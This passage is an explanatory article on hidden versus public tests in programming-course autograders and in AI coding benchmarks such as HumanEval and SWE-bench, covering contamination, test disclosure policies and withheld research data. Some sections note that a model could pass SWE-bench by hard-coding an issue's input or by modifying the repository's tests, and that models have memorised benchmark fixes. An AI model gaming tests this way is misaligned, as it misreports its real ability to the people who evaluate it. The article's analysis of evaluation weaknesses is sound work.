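# Hidden and public tests: what programming autograders show about contamination in AI coding benchmarks

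## How tests grade programs, and who the tests are hidden from

An autograder is software that grades a submitted program, usually by running it against tests. Universities have used autograders since the 1960s, and rely on them more as programming courses grow and time for marking stays short. AI researchers evaluate language models in much the same way, by giving a model a programming task, running the code it writes, and checking the results. A coding benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks with a common scoring rule.

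Most studies of autograders do not release the data behind their results, so other researchers cannot repeat them. The best-known coding benchmarks, by contrast, are public, and models have learned parts of them during training. People in both fields speak of "hidden" tests, but the term is unclear unless they say who cannot see the tests.

### Unit tests and test suites

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The Python documentation's *unittest* page uses the term "test case" for the smallest such check, and "test suite" for a collection of them. In the programming language Python, one line is enough:

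`assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2`

The line calls a function named `median` on a list of three numbers and stops with an error unless the answer is 2. A student who writes a correct function but names it `middle` will fail, so instructors who grade with tests have to specify function names, and often the exact output format, in advance.

Running tests is the most common way to grade programs automatically. *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 121 papers from 2017 to 2021. Most of the tools that run a student's program use unit tests. Other tools inspect the program's text without running it, often by comparing it with a reference solution, a program known to be correct.

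The solver is the student or AI model that writes the program. A public test is one whose input and expected result the solver can see while working. A hidden test counts towards the grade, but the solver does not see its content while working. Messer and colleagues found that some courses hand out the whole test suite before the deadline, some hand out part of it, and some hand out none. Instructors typically share all the tests when an assignment is for practice. When the grade counts, they usually hold back some or all of the tests, mainly so that students cannot write the expected answers straight into their programs.

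### One task and eight tests

Suppose an instructor asks students to write a function `median` that takes a non-empty list of numbers and returns the median, which is the middle number of the sorted list, or the mean of the two middle numbers if the list has an even length.

The word "non-empty" matters because there is more than one reasonable way to handle an empty list. Python's own median function raises an error on empty data, according to the Python documentation's *statistics* page, while a median exercise on the teaching site Invent with Python requires `None`, Python's value for "nothing". A solver could not guess which behaviour an instructor had in mind. If the task left the case open and a hidden test checked it, that test would contain a hidden requirement, meaning behaviour that is needed to pass but that the task description neither states nor lets the solver infer.

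The instructor writes eight tests and shows the student three of them. Here is a program from a student who has read the three public tests and nothing else:

```python
def median(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 2
    if numbers == [5]:
        return 5
    return 2.5
```

This program computes nothing. It recognises two of the public inputs, returns the answers, and gives 2.5 for everything else because the last public test expects 2.5. Programmers call this hard-coding. A correct program sorts the list and looks at the middle:

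```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:
        return ordered[middle]
    return (ordered[middle - 1] + ordered[middle]) / 2
```

A third student makes an honest mistake and writes `sorted(set(numbers))` instead of `sorted(numbers)`. Python's `set` removes duplicates, so this program gives wrong answers for some lists that contain them. The results for the three programs are as follows.

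| Test | Input | Expected | Hard-coded program | Program that drops duplicates | Correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public 1 | [3, 1, 2] | 2 | pass | pass | pass |
| Public 2 | [5] | 5 | pass | pass | pass |
| Public 3 | [4, 1, 3, 2] | 2.5 | pass | pass | pass |
| Hidden 1 | [7, 7, 1] | 7 | fail (2.5) | fail (4) | pass |
| Hidden 2 | [10, 2] | 6 | fail (2.5) | pass | pass |
| Hidden 3 | [-5, 0, -1] | -1 | fail (2.5) | pass | pass |
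| Hidden 4 | [9, 1, 8, 2, 7] | 7 | fail (2.5) | pass | pass |
| Hidden 5 | [1.5, 0.5, 2.5, 3.5] | 2 | fail (2.5) | pass | pass |

The three programs are indistinguishable on the public tests alone. The hidden tests fully expose the hard-coded program and also catch an honest mistake that the public tests missed. They catch the mistake only because the instructor thought to include a list with a repeated number. If the first hidden test had been [7, 6, 1], the faulty program would have passed every test.

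What the student finds out depends on the software. Otter-Grader, an autograder that can run on the course platform Gradescope, lets the instructor choose which tests to hide. According to Otter-Grader's *Grading on Gradescope*, a student who fails only hidden tests, as the hard-coding student would, sees a box headed "Public Tests" with the message "All tests passed". If the instructor has chosen to release the grader's printed output, the student learns after grades come out that some hidden test failed, but not what it contained.

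Some course autograders add up points for each test, so the student with the duplicates bug would get seven eighths of the marks for passing seven of the eight tests. Coding benchmarks are usually stricter. They count a program as correct only if it passes every grading test for its task, so a program that passes seven of eight tests gets no more credit than one that passes none. The benchmark score is the pass rate, which is the share of tasks for which the submitted program is correct.

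### From small functions to real repositories

Early coding benchmarks resemble the median task repeated many times. HumanEval, which OpenAI researchers introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), has 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model gets a description and the first line of the function and has to write the rest. The researchers released HumanEval on GitHub, the website where many software projects keep their code. They had written the problems by hand because their models had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, which already held solutions to problems from many existing collections.

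Newer benchmarks of this kind have kept the same shape. In *CodeEval* (2026), each record holds a problem, its "canonical solution" and its tests, and anyone can download the lot. (The vocabulary can confuse here. In machine learning, a "test set" is a set of tasks used for evaluation. Each task in a coding test set has unit tests of its own.)

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, took their tasks from real software maintenance instead. On GitHub, a project lives in a repository, which holds the code and the history of every change to it. Users report bugs or ask for features by opening an issue. A programmer who wants to fix the problem submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they are satisfied. Careful programmers put two things in a pull request: the repair, and a test that would have caught the bug. SWE-bench depends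 on that habit. The construction went like this:

1. The researchers collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories, among them the web framework Django and the algebra system SymPy.
2. They kept the pull requests that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. That left 11,407.
3. They split each pull request in two. Changes to test files became the "test patch". Everything else became the "gold patch", SWE-bench's name for the reference solution. (A patch is a file that lists which lines to add and remove.)
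4. They took the code as it stood before the pull request, added the new tests and ran them. Then they applied the gold patch and ran the tests again. A task survived only if everything installed and ran, and at least one test went from failing to passing.

After the last step, 2,294 tasks remained. The researchers also removed tasks where the first run produced errors typical of a missing name. In those tasks, the tests probably call a function that the fix introduced, and no solver could be expected to guess its name.

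The two runs separate fail-to-pass tests from regression tests. A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, so it checks whether the solver has fixed the problem. A regression test passes on both, and checks that the solver has not broken something else. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and 60% of tasks have exactly one. The median task also has 51 regression tests.

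One of the shorter tasks in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) concerns `kernS`, a SymPy function that turns text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that it crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The fail-to-pass test adds a single line, which checks that `kernS` now turns this text into the right expression. OpenAI had hired software developers to review the tasks, and the reviewer found no faults in this one, noting that the issue is clear and the test accepts any valid repair. But the test uses the same input as the issue, so it would also accept an invalid patch that recognised that one piece of text and returned the expected expression, just as the public tests accept the hard-coded median program.

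The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. Jimenez and colleagues leave out comments written after work on the fix had begun, because those could give the solution away. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has about 438,000 lines, and the gold patch adds or removes about 33 lines. The evaluator applies the model's patch and runs the fail-to-pass and regression tests, all of which must pass.

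OpenAI states that the agent, meaning the model together with the software that lets it act, does not see the tests. This is true of the new tests, which exist only in the test patch, but many of the regression tests were in the repository long before the issue. A model that can browse the repository can open and run those older tests, though it does not know which of them will count. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which describes how that research group runs the benchmark, mentions an instruction to the model not to modify the tests. That instruction would make little sense if there were none to modify.

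Epoch AI also tries to prevent the model from looking up how a human fixed the bug during a run. It runs the model in a sealed container with no network access and deletes all repository history later than the original issue.

In 2023 the best model in the original SWE-bench experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. In 2024 OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that had passed the developers' review. By February 2026 the top score on that subset was 80.9%. How much of the rise reflects skill depends partly on who could see the tasks and their solutions before the run.

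### Three parties

Three parties may or may not see a given piece of evaluation material.

The solver comes first in most discussions, and the question there is what a student or model can see while working on the task.

Tests can also be hidden from whoever builds or trains the system under evaluation, which is the company that trains a language model or the developer who writes an autograder. Machine-learning researchers use the term "held-out set" for test items they keep from these people so that nobody can tune the system to those items.

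Outside researchers are everyone else who might want to repeat an evaluation or run it on a different system. A withheld dataset is a set of tasks, tests, submissions or human grades that a study reports results on but does not release to them.

| | Solver, while working | Builder or trainer of the system under evaluation | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| University course | The student sees the task and any public tests, but not the hidden tests | Nobody builds a student; the instructor who teaches the student usually has every test | Usually nothing, since courses seldom publish their assignments |
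| Typical autograding study | Students see whatever their course showed them | The tool's developer usually runs the evaluation, and so has the tasks, tests, submissions and grades | The published paper, but seldom the data |
| SWE-bench | The model sees the issue and the old code, including old tests, but not the new tests or the gold patch | Everything | Everything |

The last row is the one people most often get wrong. SWE-bench hides its new tests from the model at run time, and the same tests are public on the internet. Jimenez and colleagues put all the finished tasks, with gold patches and test patches, into one file that anyone can download. The SWE-bench documentation shows how to load it with two lines of Python. Anyone may also grade a model on their own computer, which would be impossible without the tests. And withdrawing the file would not undo much, because the original pull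 requests were on GitHub before the benchmark existed. (A sister benchmark, SWE-bench Multimodal, does keep a private test set, and researchers can grade against it only through the organisers' own tool.)

A sealed container therefore stops a model from looking up the answer during a SWE-bench run, but it doesn't help if the answer was already in the model's training data. The presence of benchmark tasks, solutions or tests in training data is called contamination, and it can happen unintentionally. A company that trains on a large share of public code will collect the 12 repositories unless it filters them out. OpenAI warned in 2024 that large models were likely to be contaminated, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes.

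SWE-bench also describes training a model, SWE-Llama, on 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests. The pairs came from 37 repositories that are not in the benchmark, so the added data did not overlap with it. The researchers had no such control over the earlier training of CodeLlama, the existing model they started from, or of the commercial models they compared with SWE-Llama.

Researchers often call tests hidden without making clear whether they are hidden from the model solving the task or from the people training it. The SWE-bench paper describes its test patches as containing "unseen tests", which is true of the model during a run. *Text-to-Code Generation with Modality-relative Pre-training* (2024) refers to HumanEval's "held-out unit tests" and, in a footnote to the same sentence, links to the public page that holds them. These tests are left out of the prompt but are available to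 anyone who trains a model, which *Eval Factsheets* (2025) lists among HumanEval's known limitations. The 2024 paper's team evidently knew of the risk, because they searched their own training data for exact copies of the task descriptions and found one from HumanEval.

### Two comparisons

The table allows two different comparisons between education and AI, and they answer different questions.

A solver, whether a student or a model, receives a task and writes a program, and a suite of tests that the solver may not have seen decides the result. Comparing the two kinds of solver helps in asking what hidden tests prevent, and whether they are fair to someone who has only the task description. The comparison can also cover what solvers see before they start work. OpenAI likens training on benchmark problems to giving students the questions and answers of an upcoming exam: they may not memorise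 the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them.

Researchers evaluate autograders as well as models. They run the autograder on a set of student programs and check its grades against some standard, often the grades that human markers gave. In one study that Messer and colleagues describe, Chou and Chen ran their tool on six assignments from a single undergraduate course, and on average about 70% of its grades matched the human ones. The human grades were the standard in that study, as the fail-to-pass and regression tests are in SWE-bench. The important differences are in whether outsiders can get the data and whether the people who built the system had it first. In the typical autograding study, the developer has the data and outsiders do not. Outsiders therefore have little means of finding out whether developers tune their tools to the data they report on, though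 this is not evidence that they do. With SWE-bench, outsiders can check everything, but everyone who trains a model can get the answers too.

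## Hidden tests in programming courses: what they prevent and what they cost

An instructor who hides a test must decide what to tell students who fail it, and when. Courses differ widely on this, and most research on hidden tests in teaching is about these decisions. Researchers have seldom compared a course that hides its tests with the same course showing them.

### Between showing everything and showing nothing

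In the `median` example, one student's program drops duplicates, so it returns 4 instead of 7 for the list [7, 7, 1]. Depending on the course, the student might see any of the following before the deadline.

| Policy | What the student sees |
|---|---|
| Test code published | `assert median([7, 7, 1]) == 7`, to run at home |
| Input and output shown | Input [7, 7, 1], expected 7, got 4 |
| Test name and result | "Repeated values: failed" |
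| Number passed | 7 of 8 |
| One result for the whole suite | Failed |
| Hidden results after the deadline | Three public tests, all passed |

The distinction between hidden and public tests is loose, because a hidden test can still reveal the bug if it has a name like "Repeated values" instead of "Hidden 1". Grading software often lets the instructor decide how much students see. On the grading platform CodeGrade, students see each test's name, weight and result, and the instructor can show or hide its input and output, according to CodeGrade's *Student Experience*. The company recommends showing everything if the aim is feedback.

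With Otter-Grader on Gradescope, the student with the duplicates bug is in the last row of the table and sees only "All tests passed" under the heading "Public Tests". The message is accurate, but a student who overlooks the heading could easily take it for the final result. If the student also fails a public test, the output of that test appears, with no information about the hidden ones. The instructor can turn on the `show_hidden` setting to add a box for each question with its hidden test results, but the boxes appear only after the instructor publishes the grades, when it is usually too late to fix anything.

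Some courses let students check their work against hidden tests before the deadline, but limit how often. An early example is Marmoset, a submission system that Jaime Spacco developed for a 2006 PhD thesis, according to the University of Maryland's *The Marmoset Project*. Instructors can sort their tests into public, release and secret ones, according to the University of Waterloo's setup notes. Waterloo's rules for students say that someone whose program passes all the public tests may spend a "release token" to get information about the release tests. Students normally start with three tokens per question and regain one every 12 hours, up to a maximum of three. A student who runs out just before the deadline can still submit, but won't find out how the program did.

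Spacco wanted the tokens to make students start early and think critically about their work. Rationing also limits how much students can work out about a hidden test by changing their program and resubmitting it. But it does not always make students start earlier. *A Comparison of Immediate and Scheduled Feedback in Introductory Programming Projects* (Leinonen, Denny and Whalley, 2022) describes a similar scheme by Irwin and Edwards, in which each submission drained an "energy bar" that slowly refilled. Irwin and Edwards hoped students would start sooner, but the students only submitted less often.

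### What unseen tests catch

The simplest reason to hide tests is to prevent hard-coding. The worry is reasonable, but none of the studies discussed here counted how many students hard-coded answers. The evidence that unseen tests catch honest mistakes is much better.

The largest of these studies comes from CS 61A, an introductory course at the University of California, Berkeley, with about 1,400 students. In *Fuzz Testing Projects in Massive Courses*, Sridhara, Hou and colleagues studied the course's first project of autumn 2015, a simulator for a dice game called Hog. Two players take turns rolling up to ten dice, and the first to end a turn with at least 100 points wins. For the hardest question, students had to write the main loop, which plays a whole game and keeps score.

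Students had nine hand-written tests for this question. When they failed one, they saw the test, the expected value and the value their own program had returned. Students who passed all nine then faced a fuzz test, which runs a program on many random inputs. It worked as follows:

1. The instructors generated 100 random games, fixing both players' strategies and every roll of the dice.
2. They ran the reference solution on all 100 games.
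3. They combined the results into a hash, a short string of characters that anyone can compute from the results but that does not reveal them.
4. They gave the hash to the students. The autograder played the same 100 games with the student's program and checked whether its hash matched.

Students could run the fuzz test as often as they liked, but they learned only whether their program had passed, not which games it had scored wrong or what the correct scores were.

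Of the 1,355 students who attempted the question, 656 (48.4%) at some point had a program that passed the nine visible tests but failed the fuzz test. The errors were mostly ordinary, and the most common included forgetting to switch players after a turn, stopping the game after two turns, and treating 2 as a nonprime number. Sridhara and colleagues conclude that without the fuzz test about half the course would have moved on with a faulty program.

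The fuzz test missed some errors too. The researchers later ran 1,000 random games on 173,468 saved versions of the students' programs and found 1,235 distinct errors. The original 100 games would have caught 92.7% of the faulty versions, so some students had received full marks for faulty programs.

The 48.4% measures the weakness of nine particular tests. It would probably have been about the same if the instructors had published all 100 games, except that students could then have hard-coded the answers. It is therefore hard to tell from this study what the secrecy added.

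### Letting the autograder do the debugging

Instructors also hide tests, or say little about them, because they want students to find their own mistakes. Zamprogno, Holmes and Baniassad (2020), in *Nudging Student Learning Strategies Using Formative Feedback in Automatically Graded Assessments*, had watched students at the University of British Columbia try to "debug their solutions into existence", making quick changes in the hope that a test would pass. In a third-year software engineering course, pairs of students wrote a program of about 2,500 lines and could run the autograder once every 12 hours. The autograder used to list every failing test by name, and students argued on the class forum about what the names meant.

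The researchers replaced the list with 14 features of the program, each with a count such as "3/4". A second set of tests gave no results until after the deadline. Scores hardly changed between the previous term (380 students) and the new one (384 students). The median rose by one percent and the mean fell by one percent. Forum posts dropped from 3.0 to 2.2 per student, and requests for hints about a particular test disappeared, unsurprisingly, since students no longer knew the names of the tests.

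Zamprogno and colleagues surveyed students about what they did after a bad result. Of 237 usable answers, 146 mentioned looking at their own tests, 87 mentioned writing new ones, and 58 mentioned going back to the project specification. The instructors wanted to encourage these habits, but they had no matching survey from the earlier term, so it is unclear how many students had already worked this way. The similar scores suggest that the vaguer feedback did no obvious harm to the projects, but they are not evidence that students became better at testing.

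*Coding Competency and Confidence to Prepare for Opportunity*, by Weaver-Rosen and Bandyopadhyay (2025), examines whether hidden tests reduce over-reliance on an autograder. They taught numerical methods to 177 mechanical engineering students at Texas A&M University, most of whom had little programming experience. The instructors hid some tests until after the final submission but told students that these tests existed. The share of hidden tests grew during the semester, and by the end there was no autograder. The instructors compare this to gradually removing the training wheels from a bicycle.

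Only six students answered the survey about the group project, and only ten answered the one about the individual assignments. Four of the six agreed that hidden tests had helped them learn to test and debug independently, but the paper's abstract says students reported that the hidden tests did not help. Opinions on the individual assignments were mixed. With so few replies, no comparison group and no measure of debugging skill other than the students' own opinion, the study can't settle whether hidden tests help students learn these skills.

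Another approach is to keep the same feedback but make students wait for it or lose marks for repeated submissions. Leinonen and colleagues compared two years of an introductory C programming course. In 2019, 952 students could submit before two optional interim deadlines and then learn what share of the tests they had passed on each task. In 2020, 918 students got the same kind of result immediately, but only during the last five days. They could submit twice per task without penalty, then lost 10% of the marks for each further submission, up to 70%. Submission patterns differed between the two schemes, especially among weaker students.

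The same paper describes a harsher penalty, in which Baniassad and colleagues deducted marks when a new submission scored lower than an earlier one. Students tested their own work more, and some became anxious. Both schemes changed how students used the autograder without changing what it revealed, so we can't learn much from either about hiding tests.

### Knowing that a test failed, but not why

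The closest thing to a direct experiment on disclosure is a small study at Western Washington University, *Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments* (2019). Hao, Wilson and colleagues randomly divided 46 students in a second programming course among three lab sessions. All of them could run the instructors' tests as often as they liked. One session saw only what each test was about and whether it passed. Another also saw the expected output and their program's actual output. The third saw all of this plus hints for common mistakes. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the three assignments.

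| What students saw | Students | Assignment 1 | Assignment 2 | Assignment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and result of each test | 16 | 70.0 | 64.5 | 79.5 |
| The same, with expected and actual output | 15 | 95.4 | 86.3 | 83.8 |
| The same, with output and hints | 15 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 91.7 |

Students who saw only the results did significantly worse overall, and the hints made no significant difference. It is uncertain how much worse they did, because the gap between the first two rows was 25 points on the first assignment and only 4 on the last. Each policy also applied to a whole lab session, so other differences between the sessions could have contributed. An expected output also tells students part of what they need to do to pass, so we would expect it to raise scores on that assignment whether or not anyone learned more.

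The students with the least information also submitted the most, particularly in the last days before a deadline. Hao and colleagues think these students were stuck and kept submitting because they couldn't tell whether they were on the right track. Earlier researchers had often seen frequent submissions as a sign that students were gaming the system.

But students may also submit more because the feedback is useful. In *A Case For Reflection In Autograding*, Hogg (2024) gave two groups in a second programming course the same assignment with different autograders. One reported its steps, the expected result and the actual result. The other tested each function separately from the rest of the student's code and reported exactly what had gone wrong. Students with the second autograder submitted 14.8 times on average and finished with an average grade of 96.4, compared with 6.6 submissions and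 a grade of 81.1 for the others.

Part of that advantage appeared on the first submission, before anyone had received feedback, because the new tests could give credit for working functions that the old ones could not check separately. Hogg graded the final programs by hand and concluded that the better explanations mattered more. Neither autograder required students to read the test code, so an instructor can keep a test's code private and still explain a failure well, but the explanation reveals the case that the test covers.

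Vague feedback also creates work for teaching staff. In *When is Automated Feedback a Barrier to Timely Feedback?*, Keefer and DeOrio (2022) analysed 105,941 visits to office hours in 17 computing courses at a large public university. In courses that told students which hidden tests they had failed, but gave no details, the average wait for help was 63 minutes, compared with 40 to 44 minutes under the other policies. The conversations were about equally long, so the longer waits probably came from more students asking for help. Keefer and DeOrio report that the most frequent question in one such course was "Why am I failing this test case?"

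Courses that gave no hidden-test results before the deadline had some of the shorter waits at office hours. Fewer of their students went, perhaps because they did not know anything was wrong. A short wait may therefore mean that students have understood their mistakes, or that they do not yet know about them. The courses also differed in subject and level, so the feedback policy may not explain the whole difference.

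Keefer and DeOrio also followed a web systems course through a change of policy, with the same professor, projects and tests in both semesters. In the first semester, students saw whether they had passed each test, but not the test code. In the next, the instructors published two thirds of the tests, with detailed output, and withheld results for the remaining third until after the deadline. Students therefore could no longer see their full score before the deadline, or keep coming back for help until it reached 100%. The average wait for help fell from 69 minutes to 52, and any of these changes could have shortened it.

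For students in CS 61A, the main drawback of the fuzz test's secrecy was lost time. They took a median of 3.4 hours to fix an error it found, compared with 18 minutes for an error found by a visible test. In a survey with 1,245 responses, 19% said they had spent more than four hours on fuzz test errors. Because the autograder gave no details, students who wanted help had to show their code to an instructor, and the median reply time for a private post was 2.3 hours. Sridhara and colleagues attribute the slow repairs partly to the hidden output and partly to the more obscure errors that the fuzz test found. They had no comparison group that saw the failing games, so they couldn't measure how much of the 3.4 hours was due to the secrecy.

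Students expressed frustration in most of the courses where researchers asked for comments. Several at Texas A&M complained about the deliberately vague messages, and one wrote that repeated debugging kept producing the same errors. Weaver-Rosen and Bandyopadhyay consider the vagueness desirable and plan to explain it better. There is less evidence that students find hidden tests unfair. In a second-year course at British Columbia, students who failed a multiple-choice quiz got a list of topics to revise but not the questions, and one called this "rather ridiculous and flawed". Only 4 of 258 respondents made such negative comments, but the survey asked how they prepared for a retake, not whether the policy was fair. Students have a stronger complaint when a hidden test requires something the task never mentioned, because then the test is at fault as well as the feedback.

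### Hints, failing tests or neither

If students need more help than "failed", it does not have to be the hidden test itself. Heickal and Lan (2026), in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, tried two alternatives in a Python course in autumn 2025. Their dataset, ProgFeed, covers 6,693 submissions from 215 students, who worked on 43 problems in 17 labs. Students could submit as often as they liked, and always saw whether they had passed the instructor's tests. After a failed submission, one of three things happened:

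- The student got no further help.
- An AI model, GPT-4o mini, wrote a new test that the student's program was supposed to fail, with its input and expected output.
- The same model wrote a short hint in plain English, without code or test cases.

The researchers randomised the feedback within each lab and reassigned students between labs. On the next attempt, students improved their pass rate 31% of the time without AI help, 33% after a failing test and 35% after a hint, but these differences were not statistically significant.

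Hints did better over a whole problem. The odds that a student eventually solved a problem were about 2.3 times as high with hints as with no AI feedback. If 80% of students would have solved a problem without feedback, for example, that would raise the share to about 90%. Students with hints also needed slightly fewer attempts. Failing tests were not significantly associated with eventual success and, if anything, went with slower progress.

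In the Western Washington experiment, by contrast, students did much better when they saw expected outputs, which came from the instructors' own tests. Only 66% of the AI model's tests were valid. Another 24% had an expected answer that did not match the reference solution's output, and 10% did not expose any error in the student's program. A wrong expected answer could easily lead a beginner to break working code. Even valid tests did not reduce the number of further submissions, and Heickal and Lan suspect that beginners often do not know how to use a counterexample.

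Despite the randomisation, Heickal and Lan call their results associations, not causal effects, because students received AI feedback only after failing. The experiment also did not vary whether tests were hidden, since every group saw the same verdicts on the instructor's tests. It does suggest that an instructor can keep those tests private and still give useful help.

### Better scores and better learning

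Nearly all of these results concern the assignment on which students received the feedback. Researchers measured scores, attempts, debugging time or time in a queue. A course is supposed to teach students to write and test programs on their own, but a student can get a perfect score with a lot of help from the autograder without becoming much more able to do so.

*A Survey on Feedback Types in Automated Programming Assessment Systems*, by Frankford, Antensteiner and colleagues (2025), goes a little further, because independent instructors wrote a separate set of tests to score the final programs. Fitting a program to the visible feedback would therefore have helped a student less. The 212 students, at two Austrian universities, averaged 41 out of 100 when they saw only compiler and program output, 58 when they saw unit-test results, and 65 with hints from an AI model. Each exercise came with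 only one kind of feedback, and the researchers caution that differences in difficulty between exercises may have affected the scores. The students did all the work with help in a single 90-minute session, so the scores don't measure what they could do a week later without it.

Opinions are not a good substitute for such a measurement. In the follow-up survey, 56% of respondents chose unit tests as the most helpful feedback and 26% chose the AI hints, although students had scored higher with the hints.

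Some evidence suggests that the gap between scores and learning is real. Frankford and colleagues describe a large randomised study in which Ahmed and colleagues gave beginners tailored help with compilation errors. The students fixed their errors more efficiently in the lab but did no better in the exam. The study did not look at hidden tests, but better feedback on tests could plausibly have the same effect.

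None of these studies isolates the effect of hiding tests on learning. Researchers would need to give students the same assignment and tests, show the tests to a randomly chosen half, and later examine everyone without an autograder. The Western Washington experiment roughly matches the first part of this design, up to the later exam. ProgFeed may contain data that could stand in for that exam, because its students also did optional exercises without AI feedback, which could show what they had learned. Heickal and Lan have released the data, but their analysis covers only short-term results. Fairness is one obstacle to a proper experiment. At British Columbia, Zamprogno and colleagues gave every student the new feedback so that nobody would have an advantage, and could therefore compare them only with the previous term's students.

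In the meantime, instructors have to use tests both to help students and to grade them, and these uses conflict. Once a student has used a test to fix a program, passing that test is weaker evidence that the program works on other inputs. The web systems course and the British Columbia course both addressed this by using some tests for feedback and keeping others private for grading. This seems a sensible default, as long as the private tests cover the same features as the feedback tests. When the British Columbia instructors sorted their tests by feature, they found no private tests for one of the operators that students had to implement.

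Instructors also keep tests secret after a course ends, because writing new ones every year is a lot of work. Fuzz tests reduce that work. An instructor can publish this year's random inputs with their answers after grading and generate new ones for the next class. This works only if there is a reference solution and the task description determines one correct output for every input. Random inputs can also take a long time to reach a rare case. When the Berkeley researchers ran their 1,000 games, one common mistake, involving the tens digit of numbers above 100, did not show up until game 546.

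## Why autograding tools cannot be compared when their data are withheld

Strickroth and Striewe (2022) report in *Building a Corpus of Task-Based Grading and Feedback Systems* that researchers have published results on several hundred such systems over the last few decades. It is hard to find out which of them grades best, because most developers test their tool on programs from a single course and keep those programs private. Nobody else can then run a second tool on the same programs.

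### Three ways to follow up a result

Suppose a paper reports that its autograder agreed with human graders on 90% of submissions. Another researcher could follow up on this result in three ways, which have common names, though usage varies between fields.

| | Programs and human grades | Tool | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Same | Same | Is the 90% right? |
| Replication | New | Same | Does the tool do as well elsewhere? |
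| Comparison | Same | Different | Would another tool have done better? |

When a dataset is withheld, only the original team can reproduce the results or compare other tools on the same data. Other researchers can still try to replicate the results in a new course if they can get the tool or rebuild it from the paper's description, but what they find may be hard to interpret. If the tool agrees with human graders on only 75% of the new submissions, the original figure may have been wrong, the new students may make mistakes that the tool handles badly, or the new graders may be stricter. The researchers would need the original data to tell these explanations apart.

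Someone who has both tools can also compare them on new programs. This comparison is valid, but it doesn't explain the two published figures, and someone has to collect and grade the programs first.

Kiesler, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2023), in *Where's the Data?*, cite an earlier finding that reproductions and replications make up less than 3% of research on computer science education.

### What 121 papers released

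Messer and colleagues reviewed 121 papers from 2017 to 2021 and found that 84% did not provide the dataset behind the evaluation. They suggest that this may be because 66% used assignments from a particular course and another 10% used exams, which instructors don't usually publish.

About 90% of the papers included some evaluation, but the tool's own developers usually carried it out. The most common methods were surveying students about the tool (24%) and comparing its output with manual grading (22%). Only 9% compared it with another automated tool. Releasing the students' programs would help others check both kinds of comparison, but not the opinion surveys.

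Messer and colleagues looked more closely at a third of the evaluations, and most of the tools had done well. These results are less reassuring because the tests were not independent, and developers may have tuned their tools to the data they report on.

Independent evaluators sometimes find weaknesses that a favourable average would hide. In one of the few such studies in the review, Bey and colleagues compared two autograders in a large online course. One used unit tests and the other compared programs with reference solutions. The second usually did as well as the first, but it gave lower grades to correct programs that solved the problem in an unusual way.

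Even the studies that used human grades are difficult to line up, because they measured different things:

- Chou and Chen's 70%, mentioned earlier, was the share of their tool's grades that exactly matched a person's.
- Liebenberg and Pieterse reported a correlation of 0.789 between automated and manual marks on 77 exams.
- Arifi and colleagues reported that repairing programs that would not compile raised their autograder's precision from 81% to 85%.
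- Insa and Silva treated their tool's grades as the correct ones and looked for errors by the human graders.

Readers cannot rank these tools from the figures. A correlation, for example, measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. An autograder that gave every student exactly 20 points fewer than the human grader did would correlate perfectly with the human marks but never match them. With the underlying marks, anyone could calculate whichever measure they needed.

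More recent work on feedback has the same problem. *Navigating the landscape of automated feedback generation techniques for programming exercises* (Kumar, Lones and colleagues, 2025) found that many studies depend on benchmarks that are not public, which limits reproduction and independent evaluation.

### When 80% may be better than 90%

Two percentages that measure the same thing may still not be comparable, because they also depend on which programs the students wrote.

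One autograding tool may agree with human graders more often than another because of the programs it was tested on. Suppose tool A labels programs as correct or faulty, and its labels match the human graders' labels on 90% of submissions. Tool B does the same job in another course, and its labels match on 80%. If 85% of the programs in A's course were correct, compared with 50% in B's, then labelling every program correct without examining it would have scored 85% in the first course and 50% in the second.

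Tool A therefore improved on this useless grader by 5 of a possible 15 points, a third of the gap to perfect agreement. Tool B improved on it by 30 of a possible 50 points, or 60% of the gap, so B is well ahead by this measure.

This doesn't prove that B is the better tool either. Suppose each course has 100 submissions, and B handles both kinds of program equally well, accepting 40 of the 50 correct ones and rejecting 40 of the 50 faulty ones. If it kept up those rates, its agreement would be 80% in any course. Tool A could have reached 90% in several ways, including the following two.

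| | Correct programs A accepts | Faulty programs A rejects | Agreement in A's course | Expected agreement in B's course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient version of A | 83 of 85 | 7 of 15 | 90% | 72% |
| Balanced version of A | 78 of 85 | 12 of 15 | 90% | 86% |

The lenient version misses more than half of the faulty programs, but this barely lowers its accuracy in a course where most programs are correct. It would do worse than B in B's course, while the balanced version would do better than B in both courses. Either version could have produced the published 90%, so a reader cannot tell which tool to choose.

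If both papers reported how many correct and faulty programs their tools got right, a reader could do this calculation. The reader would still have to assume that each tool would do as well on other students' mistakes, which may be false. A beginner's missing return statement is easier to catch than a more advanced student's failure to handle one rare input. Running both tools on the same programs avoids the assumption, at least for those programs.

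In Liebenberg and Pieterse's study, automated and manual marks correlated highly overall, but they differed greatly for failing students and much less for strong ones. The same autograder would probably have looked more reliable in a course with fewer failing students.

### Different tests give different grades

A dataset also needs to include the tests. Clegg, McMinn and Fraser (2020), in *The Influence of Test Suite Properties on Automated Grading of Programming Exercises*, illustrate this with a function that should return the absolute value of a number. The faulty version returns negative numbers unchanged, for example -42 instead of 42. The grade is the share of tests that the program passes, so it depends on how many of the tests use negative numbers.

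| Inputs in the test suite | Grade |
|---|---|
| 42 | 100% |
| -42 | 0% |
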